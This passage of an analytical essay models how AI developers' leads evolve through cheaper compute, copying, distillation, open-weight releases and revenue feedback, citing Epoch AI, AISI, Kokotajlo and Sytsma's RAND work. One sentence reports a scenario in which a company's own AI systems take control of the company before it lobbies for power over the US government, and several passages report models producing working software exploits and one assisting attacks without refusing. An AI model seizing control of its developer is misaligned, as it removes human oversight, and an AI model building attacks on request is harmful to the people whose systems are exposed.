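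Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past savings have favoured large models because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would work well at that scale. If compute had been scarce, they might have found better ways to train small models. A rival that is short of chips has reason to look for those methods today, but it is at a disadvantage in finding the biggest improvements. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances it surveyed took a lot of compute to develop and test. A well-funded leader will therefore probably find the next one first, and the rival's costs won't fall until it learns how the method works.

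### The cost of running a model

After training a model, the rival has to pay to run it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, matched benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attribute about 3-fold of this to better algorithms. For this estimate, they used only models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps the profit margin on those low, and then removed the effect of cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3-fold estimate a 90 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 6.8.

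Some estimates of the decline are much larger. OpenAI has mentioned a 40-fold decline a year, and Epoch AI found annual declines of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold at three levels of capability. Those figures are for the price per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. Even by the more careful measure, the price falls faster for harder problems. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

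Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year. A new capability may therefore be expensive to use at first, even for someone who has stolen the model. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to run when the leader's model first makes it possible, and the rival can spend $100,000. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, the rival has to wait 12 to 17 months for the cost to fall that far. If it also has to train the model itself, its delay is the longer of this wait and the time until it has trained the model.

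Reasoning models complicate this because they can make up for cheaper training by running longer at each use. Shah also objected to the MIRI estimate on these grounds, since it counts only the saving in training. The MIRI researcher answered that running costs are small by the standards of many malicious actors, and cited a study in which AI developed working software attacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that current models are far from causing a catastrophe, and that the cost matters for the hardest tasks they can do. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 a task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles in 2024. An attacker who needs only one success could easily pay that, but it would be much harder for a defender who has to check thousands of programs.

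### Being ahead without being alone

The leader can stay ahead of everyone else even as more actors gain a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues explain this with two effects of falling costs, both caused by the same improvements in chips or software. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given amount of money buys better performance, so actors who could already reach that level move beyond it.

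They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can reach "Capability X." As costs fall, the investor reaches it, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the investor and the company have much better models.

Their example has no numbers, so suppose X costs $6 billion today, that cost falls by a factor of six each year, and the three have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $100,000.

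| Actor | Reaches X after | Investor's effective compute by then, as a multiple of what X needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | 1.0 year | 1 |
| Company | 2.3 years | 10 |
| Individual | 6.1 years | 10,000 |

The investor always has 10 times the company's effective compute and 10,000 times the individual's, but after just 15 months it is no longer the only one with X.

Pilz and colleagues assume fixed budgets, equal access to new methods, and actors that use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, leaders have raised their spending quickly (GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3) and have stopped publishing many of their methods. Both changes widen the lead and delay, but don't prevent, the spread of X.

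A relative lead helps most in a direct contest, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, where the side with even a slightly better model can win. It helps much less against the kind of capability threshold that worried Barak's critic, and as costs fall, more people can reach every threshold each year.

### When a better model protects anyone

Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leader's models for defence. A stronger model could find weaknesses in important software so that people could fix them before weaker models were able to exploit them. It could also detect disinformation. Even if the attackers' models were nearly as good, the leader could use its larger stock of chips to run many more copies of its own.

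The delay formula gives the spending gap the leader needs to have time for all of this. For 18 months of preparation against a rival with a fixed budget, the leader must have spent F^1.5 times that budget. This is about 5 times at F = 3, 15 times at F = 6, 64 times at F = 16 and 465 times at F = 60. Uncertainty about F changes the delay only modestly but has a very large effect on the required gap. The preparation also can't start until the leader knows the capability exists, and developers sometimes miss what their models can do until the public has used them.

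In some fields, a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents, where a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for something a somewhat weaker model had designed. The leader might then need a larger advantage than it could ever have. Controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would still work, because they don't depend on who has the better model.

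In biology, the leader may also never have been the only actor with a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but a specialised model could be cheap enough for many actors to afford from the start.

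Defence can also fail for political reasons. Software that protects a power grid needs access to the grid's network and perhaps permission to act without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages. If it takes three years to get this access and permission, a leader that is two years ahead gains little from its lead.

If the danger is a model that its own developer can't control, the leader can't safely use that model for defence either. It can decline to build or release one, but at F = 6 the budget needed to build one falls to a sixth each year, so more actors can do so the longer the leader waits. Pilz and colleagues therefore think a joint pause by the leading developers would work only while few others could build such models. A longer pause would need worldwide agreement and strict control of computing power.

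Controlling computing power gets harder for the same reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the required compute falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, and points out that a government that monitors training runs above a certain size has to keep lowering the threshold. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, roughly the size of the largest known runs in 2025. Two years later the threshold would have to be 36 times lower at F = 6 and 3,600 times lower at F = 60. Eventually the training would fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, or even on a single consumer graphics card. Herd would then no longer have to hide a large data centre. If its project can use a thousandth of the compute the leader originally used, it reaches the same capability after 3.9 years at F = 6 and after 1.7 years at F = 60.

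## Copying, leaks and shared discoveries

A rival can also learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' outputs or stealing its files. This can make the rival grow very fast while it is behind. Once the two are level, the rival has nothing left to copy and has to rely on its own research.

### Adding copying to the exponential model

Take the natural logarithm of the ratio lead and call it the gap. A tenfold lead is a gap of 2.3, and parity is a gap of zero. Let a be the leader's growth rate, as before, and let b now be only the growth that the rival gets from its own research. Then

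change in the gap per year = a − b − c × gap

The last term is copying. The copying rate c is the yearly rate at which the rival closes the gap by copying, as a proportion of the gap that remains. At c = 1, copying alone would halve the gap, measured on a log scale, about every eight months, so a tenfold lead would shrink to 3.2-fold and then to 1.8-fold. This term rests on the assumption that copying works fastest when the rival is far behind, because it then has the most to learn. The assumption fails for a rival so far behind that it lacks the chips or the expertise to use what it copies.

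If the rival's own research is slower than the leader's, the gap settles at

(a − b) / c

where the leader's research widens the gap exactly as fast as copying narrows it. Suppose the leader grows 4-fold a year and the rival's own research would give it only 2-fold growth, which is half the leader's growth rate. With c = 1, the gap settles at 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693, a ratio of 2. A tenfold lead shrinks towards a twofold one, but the rival never passes. It ends up (1 − b/a) / c years behind, or six months in this case. A leader that needs to be three times as strong still loses its usable lead after 1.4 years.

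If the rival's own research is faster, copying brings the catch-up forward to

t* = (1/c) · ln(1 + c · ln K / (b − a))

In the running example, with c = 1, the rival catches up in ln 4.32 = 1.5 years instead of 3.3. If the leader needs a threefold superiority, it has six months instead of 1.7 years. Once ahead, the rival has nothing to copy, and its advantage doubles each year unless the former leader starts copying. If the former leader copies equally well, the rival's advantage levels off at a factor of two.

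The table compares two rivals of a leader that starts 10 times ahead and grows 4-fold a year. The copier would grow 2-fold a year from its own research alone, and it copies at c = 1. The independent rival grows 8-fold a year without copying.

| Years from now | Leader's ratio to the copier | Copier's growth over the past year | Leader's ratio to the independent rival | Independent rival's growth over the past year |
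|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 3.6 | 11-fold | 5 | 8-fold |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.8-fold | 2.5 | 8-fold |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.6-fold | 1.25 | 8-fold |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.2-fold | 0.6 | 8-fold |

After one year the copier looks more dangerous than the independent rival. Putting its growth into the plain exponential formula gives parity in another fifteen months. After two years both rivals are equally close to the leader, but only the independent one will pass it. If the leader disappeared, the copier's growth would be 2-fold a year. A rival's fast growth while it is behind therefore does not show how fast it would grow in front. Whether its growth slows as the gap closes is more informative.

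### Leads in ideas and leads in time

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a leader could become dominant by keeping its discoveries to itself, even if many projects advanced together. It started from a forecast by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People often took this forecast to mean that no project could dominate, since none could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI could dominate at 30 per cent or more.

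He argued from military history that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft of any period would have easily beaten those built thirty years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, or about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

To show how a project could get that far ahead, he imagined projects that each discover innovations and either publish or hoard them. Every project can use the public innovations and its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, so it discovers slightly faster and its lead grows. It can do this without out-innovating the rest of the world, because it also uses what others publish.

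Hoarding fails if secrets leak, as they did when Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't expect money to run out, since DeepMind had gone years without a profit.

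In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and a one-year lead shrinks to six months halfway through. He compared those six months to 15 to 150 years at the industrial pace, but by his own multipliers of 10 to 100, they would equal 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster than the industrial pace for six months to match the thirty years he considered sufficient.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but they remain three seconds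 apart.

Real projects don't keep every discovery to themselves. Suppose the leader finds 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. Kokotajlo likened this to a strong wind behind both cars that provides 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

Suppose the leader has 100 more ideas than the rival. Each year the world publishes 90 new ideas, the leader finds 10 of its own, and the rival finds 9. The rival therefore gains 99 ideas a year and needs about a year to gain 100. If the pace of all research doubles every year, it will be ten times as fast after 3.3 years. By then the leader will be 113 ideas ahead, but the rival will be gaining 990 a year and will need only six weeks to gain 113.

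When developers work independently, the time lag between them stays constant as growth accelerates, because each one's speed depends on its own level of capability. When most research is public, speed depends on the date instead. Both developers then speed up at the same time, so the rival covers in six weeks what took the leader much longer. Whether the time lag lasts therefore depends on how much of the acceleration comes from the leader's own progress.

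This undermines the 2019 argument because a three-year lead at today's pace is only three years' worth of discoveries. When progress is ten times faster, the rival can make those discoveries in under four months, while the leader needs a lead of thirty years' worth to dominate. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

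A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and called his own model "a bit janky". The answer depends on whether public ideas add to what each side can do or multiply it. In his model they add, so the ideas the leader keeps secret become a smaller and smaller share of the total. But if a public training method doubles the value of every chip, a leader with ten times its rival's effective compute still has ten times as much, even though the time lag shrinks.

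Kokotajlo did not give up on the conclusion altogether. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also noted that Christiano accepted that a major world power, but not a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company gaining control of the US government by lobbying and activism rather than by war, probably after its own AI systems had taken control of the company.

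Kokotajlo's 2019 premise that leaks would not speed up much matters more than his others for a leader that relies on secrecy. If research on both sides becomes ten times faster, the effect on a copier that had settled at half the leader's effective compute depends on how fast copying becomes. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the ratio stays at 2 and the lag falls from six months to under three weeks. If copying keeps its old pace, which is in effect what Kokotajlo assumed, the lag stays at six months and the ratio climbs towards 2 to the tenth power, about 1,000. After the review he still expected leaks to speed up less than technology, but no longer knew whether the difference would be enough to outweigh the shrinking time lag.

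He is probably right about some forms of copying and wrong about others. Spies still need years to win trust, and engineers still change jobs at a human pace. But a rival can use AI to reconstruct a method from public hints, or to collect a leader's outputs and train on them, and both should get faster as AI improves.

### How discoveries reach a rival

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, a gap that some developers face. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho argues that copying mainly helps a rival catch up, and that only its own innovations could take it past the frontier. Copying works the same way in the model, though Ho adds that a rival that has caught up can more easily overtake the leader with a later innovation.

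A rival can learn from what the leader publishes, even when the leader leaves out the details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But a rival still has to find out what makes a new method work and then train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving its own models in the meantime.

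Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers, and researchers from different laboratories talk to each other. Ho doubts that either much improves a rival's relative position, because people and ideas also move to the developers with the most compute, which can pay more and read what smaller competitors publish.

He finds training on a leader's outputs the most promising channel. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. Around 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

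The compute saved by training on another model's outputs varies widely. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the models reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute on a science test, and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics test. Across a broad range of abilities, Ho guesses that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold. The saving also shrinks when the copying model is much smaller. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science test, while the largest of the copies listed scored 62.1 and the smallest scored 33.8. A model that has to act in many different environments also still needs its own large-scale training by trial and reward, which its developer can't copy from transcripts.

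Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough chips can run the model that same day without doing any research. The leader can keep its own weights private, but it can't stop another developer from releasing a model that is six months behind. Then even a rival with no researchers is at most six months behind, if it can afford to run the model.

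This matters most for fixed dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could have watched for such use and blocked the account.

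Theft can have the same effect as release, but for only one rival. A thief with a copy of the leader's weights needs only chips to run them, whereas the Soviet physicists had designs but still had to make plutonium. In the copying model, theft suddenly narrows the gap. If it brought the copier level with the leader, the leader would be 1.5 times ahead again after a year and moving back toward a twofold lead, because its own research is still faster. But the thief would still have the stolen model's capabilities.

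### What secrecy can slow

Suppose the leader halves c from 1 to 0.5, for example by keeping its best models away from anyone who might train on them. If the rival's own research is half as fast as the leader's, the time lag settles at a year instead of six months, and the ratio at 4 instead of 2. The leader would have to cut c to 0.3 to keep its original tenfold lead. If the rival's own research is faster than the leader's, halving c delays catch-up only from 1.5 years to 2, and perfect secrecy would delay it to 3.3 years. Secrecy is therefore most useful against rivals that depend on the leader, and only delays catch-up by those that don't.

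No one has measured how much each channel contributes to c, so it is hard to know what it would take to halve c. Withholding a model stops rivals from training on its outputs but reduces the leader's revenue. Keeping methods secret makes them slower to reproduce. Neither measure stops rivals from learning that a new kind of model works once the leader has shown it to the public, or affects discoveries made elsewhere. If 90 per cent of useful ideas come from public research, the leader's secrecy covers only the remaining tenth.

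The leader also depends on that public research. If other projects stopped publishing and shared only among themselves, the leader would lose nine-tenths of its new ideas. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form, because AI research relies on a few talented people who talk face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might come to dominate.

### Measured lags

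Most attempts to measure a follower's lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Both comparisons also mix the effects of copying with those of the follower's own research, which benchmark scores can't separate.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average that date was four months earlier, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. To allow for noise in the scores, they counted the best model as not clearly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the data. When they required the open-weight model's estimated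 score to be strictly higher, the 2026 lag rose to six months.

Both figures probably understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap looks almost half its real size on public benchmarks. Release dates also hide some of the lead, since Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited launch. The more carefully a leader tests before release, the more of its lead they hide.

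The UK government's AI Security Institute compared models on computer attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The paper covers 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute found lags of six to ten months.

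Open-weight models may not keep gaining, despite the narrower range. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and no open-weight model in the comparison had matched them. Later results suggest a longer lag. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. In September it had found a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

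The same model can also get different results from different testers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On AISI's short cyber tasks it was five months behind. But in the longer attack it did worse than a model seven months older, and that model wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. Followers seem to catch up on short tasks before long ones.

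Claims about China often mix up these kinds of ability. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the newest American models on important benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation found K3 well behind on those, although it beat GLM-5.2.

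CAISI describes the joint results as preliminary. It also tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3 helped develop attacks without refusing. For a criminal without access to an unrestricted American model, the practical difference between K3 and the American models may be smaller than the test suggests.

The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the lag both backwards and forwards. Looking backwards, K3 was level on the Epoch index with American models 4.4 to 5.3 months older. Looking forwards, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about eleven months after its launch if both countries' trends continued, or about nine months after it on Moonshot's or Z.ai's own trend. These forecasts rely on the blogger's own estimates of both models' scores. When the forward lag is longer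 than the backward one, the follower is growing more slowly and falling further behind.

K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the commercial Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to everyday usefulness. On that index, scaling01's trend lines had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. The lines never crossed on Epoch's index, which the blogger trusts more because it accounts for how difficult each benchmark is.

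The forecast for 2027 is also doubtful because Chinese developers' faster progress may depend on their being behind. They had progressed faster than American developers on the Artificial Analysis index since the second half of 2025, and scaling01's possible explanations include that they train on American outputs and that following is easier than leading. If either is correct, the trend line has the same problem as a forecast based on the copier's first year, and Chinese progress should slow before the lines cross.

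### What a lag of months means as a ratio

The ratio equivalent to a lag is the leader's annual growth factor raised to the power of the lag in years. The last column of the table uses 14-fold growth, which is what 4-fold growth becomes after a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic.

| How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | Ratio if the leader grows 4-fold a year | Ratio if the leader grows 14-fold a year |
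|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 14 |

If effective compute grows 4-fold a year, the measured lags of four to eight months mean the leader has only 1.6 to 2.5 times the follower's effective compute. Having 3 times as much would take a lead of nine and a half months. On these figures, a leader that needs a 3-fold advantage to dominate the best followers does not have it today, though it might if its growth had sped up and theirs had not.

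These ratios are far below the tenfold difference in spending between Anthropic and its smaller Chinese competitors. The comparison is rough, because annual spending covers much more than training and the best Chinese models come from several companies. Still, it suggests that followers offset a four- to sixfold spending disadvantage through efficiency and copying, which is close to Ho's guess that training on another model's outputs gives a several-fold saving.

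The lags also give a rough estimate of c. If a follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's, a steady lag of eight months implies c = 0.75 and a lag of four months implies c = 1.5, so the example's value of 1 is within this range. But a steady lag doesn't prove that copying is responsible. On scaling01's figures, Moonshot's Epoch score has risen by 13.8 points a year and OpenAI's by 14.3. Moonshot would keep pace like this if it copied at a steady lag, or if it did independent research as fast as OpenAI.

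If American developers kept their best models private, the copier would fall behind within months, while the independent developer would carry on as before. Ho favours a third explanation, that the lag has held fairly steady because the compute gap has too. He expects export controls on chips to keep Chinese developers from narrowing that gap much over the next two or three years.

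## When revenue and deployment feed back into the lead

If a shortage of compute keeps followers behind, revenue matters too. A better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy chips for the next model and whose use reveals where the current one fails. A leader could renew its lead this way even while rivals copied its methods.

OpenAI describes its own business as such a loop. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says that growing adoption brings the company revenue, real-world feedback and a better view of future demand. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had made the same case earlier that year in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), writing in the closing passage, "Revenue funds the next leap." Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* quotes the line and says she was trying to reassure investors.

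Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the speed. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue pays for only part of the hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and the money it has raised at $141 billion. The commitments equal about 25 years of revenue at the first-half pace. A developer can order chips against income it only expects to earn, and so can a follower that convinces investors.

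### Three gaps and what moves them

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) models these loops mathematically. He compares two economies, a leader and a follower, once AI can replace human labour in every kind of work. The follower is no more reckless than the leader. Sytsma asks when an early lead becomes a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

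He tracks a technology gap (how good each side's AI is), a deployment gap (how much work each side has its AI do) and a hardware gap (how much AI each side can run). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, as in the copying model. At first the leader also gets a temporary head start in all three. Once that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = u · (deployment gap) − q · (technology gap)

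change in deployment gap = v · (technology gap) − w · (deployment gap)

change in hardware gap = n · (income gap) − h · (hardware gap)

The technology gap closes at rate q as the follower copies the leader, the deployment gap at rate w as the follower adopts AI and the leader's market fills up, and the hardware gap at rate h as the follower builds its own data centres. The letters u, v and n stand for effects that widen the gaps. Wider use helps the leader learn how to improve its AI (u), better AI is worth using more widely (v), and the leader spends part of its extra income on hardware (n). If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, q is negative and the technology gap widens by itself.

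An economy can't use more AI than its hardware can run. When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, only the part the hardware supports adds to income and learning, and the excess shrinks.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories and equipment. If investors supply it immediately, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If capital builds up slowly, the income gap is 70 per cent of that sum plus 30 per cent of the capital gap. Suppose better technology and wider deployment would eventually make the leader ten times as rich as its rival, but the two sides start with equal capital. The leader is only five times as rich at first. If capital wears out at 10 per cent a year, half of the remaining gap, measured in logarithms, appears after about ten years. Slow capital growth delays the leader's dominance but doesn't change whether the gaps eventually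 widen or close.

### When a lead renews itself

Hold the technology gap at 1. The deployment gap then settles at v/w, where the pull of better technology balances the closing rate. A deployment gap of that size can support a technology gap of (u · v)/(q · w). If this is more than 1, each trip around the loop returns more than went in. With plentiful hardware, the gaps therefore widen if

u · v > q · w

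The product of the two cross-effects has to exceed the product of the two closing rates. Sytsma gives a second route, in which technology reinforces itself faster than the deployment gap closes, but in his model any self-reinforcement is enough. If q, the rate at which the technology gap closes, is negative, the product of the closing rates is negative too, and the product of the cross-effects always exceeds it because it can't be negative.

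When hardware is the limit, learning depends on how much AI the leader can run, and the loop goes through income and investment instead. The gaps then widen if

u · n > q · (h − n)

Sytsma illustrates the possible outcomes with four scenarios. Each begins with a six-month head start, which gives the leader about 1.28 times the follower's technology, deployment and hardware, and 1.65 times its income. The last column of the table is a simplified calculation from his equations that assumes fast capital and starts when the head start ends.

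| Scenario | u · v | q · w | u · n | q · (h − n) | Income ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.55 |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 22 |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 5.9 |

In the scaling wall scenario, all three closing rates are 0.25 and the leader learns very little from use (u = 0.05). The technology gap starts at 0.25. In the first year, copying reduces it by about 0.06 and learning adds about 0.01, so the gap shrinks. After ten years the leader is only 6 per cent richer.

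The stable gap would widen if hardware were plentiful, because 0.08 is larger than 0.023. Because hardware is scarce, the gap closes instead, but so slowly that half of it would remain after about thirty years. If n were slightly higher, at 0.065 instead of 0.05, the gap would widen.

The development flywheel has q = 0.2, so the follower copies quickly, but u and v are both 0.9. Sytsma designed it to show that a lead can run away without self-improving AI. The lead does run away, though mostly because of reinvestment. The deployment gap immediately outgrows the hardware gap, and from then on the leader can learn only as fast as it adds hardware. With n = 0.1, the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's after about thirteen years. If n were 0.01, the gaps would close, however much the leader learned from each use.

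In the intelligence explosion scenario, q is −0.1 and learning is weak. The gap reaches a hundredfold after about seventeen years, later than in the flywheel scenario, because this self-reinforcement is mild by the standards of Sytsma's simulations.

These ratios are not forecasts. By year twenty, the flywheel would make the leader more than a million times as rich, because the equations let the logarithm of the ratio grow exponentially. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap would level off at some very large size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind.

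### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random, each one independently and evenly from a range.

| Quantity | Range per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback of technology (−q) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of past research; estimates of a software explosion |
| Closing rate of deployment (w) | 0.09 to 0.36 | Spread of smartphones |
| Closing rate of hardware (h) | 0.10 to 0.37 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
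| Learning from use (u) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of better AI on use (v) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Reinvestment (n) | 0.003 to 0.1 | National spending, from today's cloud computing to wartime mobilisation |

He ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and with fast or slow capital. Between 20 and 24 per cent of runs converged, whatever the head start. The share in which the leader became a hundred times as rich varied much more.

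| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap in income is extreme. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

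The head start isn't among the conditions for widening, so it can't determine whether the gaps widen, only how large they grow in twenty years. In many runs the gaps widened but stayed small. Where a widening gap fell short of a hundredfold, the leader ended only about 30 per cent richer on average.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had self-reinforcing technology. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for another 80, and learning from deployment alone for two. In Sytsma's summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcement and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcement took only three years.

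### How much the ranges decide

These shares depend on the range chosen for self-feedback, so they should not be read as probabilities. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws are positive, or about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and every positive draw makes the gaps widen. About 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the remaining 1,500.

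A reader who thinks self-reinforcement has a 20 per cent chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would expect a hundredfold gap about 20 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent. The simulations provide no evidence about which figure is better, because the chance of self-reinforcement is an input.

The upper limit of 0.50 is weakly supported. Sytsma based it on Eth and Davidson's work on a software explosion. Software that doubles every six months has a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and automated research might make it grow four times as fast, which would add 4.2. He assumed that half of this would affect the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the effect would survive as a lead over the follower, which gives just over 0.5. This figure is the speed at which the gap widens, but the model needs that speed per unit of gap. The two are equal only when the leader is 2.7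 times ahead. The same reasoning would imply stronger feedback for a smaller lead and weaker feedback for a larger one.

The lower limit may also be too cautious. The fastest copying that Sytsma allows closes the technology gap at 0.30 a year. The measured lags between AI models suggested a copying rate of 0.75 to 1.5 for a follower whose own research is half as fast as the leader's. If the closing rate were above 0.9, even the development flywheel would converge. With copying at 1 and the leader growing 4-fold a year, technology would reinforce itself on balance only if the acceleration exponent ε were above about 0.7. But Sytsma's slower rate may be reasonable, because he models an economy's technology as a whole, and factories and hospitals change more slowly than AI models do.

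Competition between today's developers looks more like convergence. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used data from LM Arena, where people vote on which model gave the better answer, and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. It found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, and that the frontier was getting more crowded. Developers kept some of their particular strengths, and customers' use of models became more varied. If use strongly reinforced a lead, we would expect the leading developer to pull away and customers to concentrate on it. But leaderboards leave out unreleased models, and a feedback loop that begins with automated research might not have started yet.

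Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. This is evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but it doesn't help estimate q.

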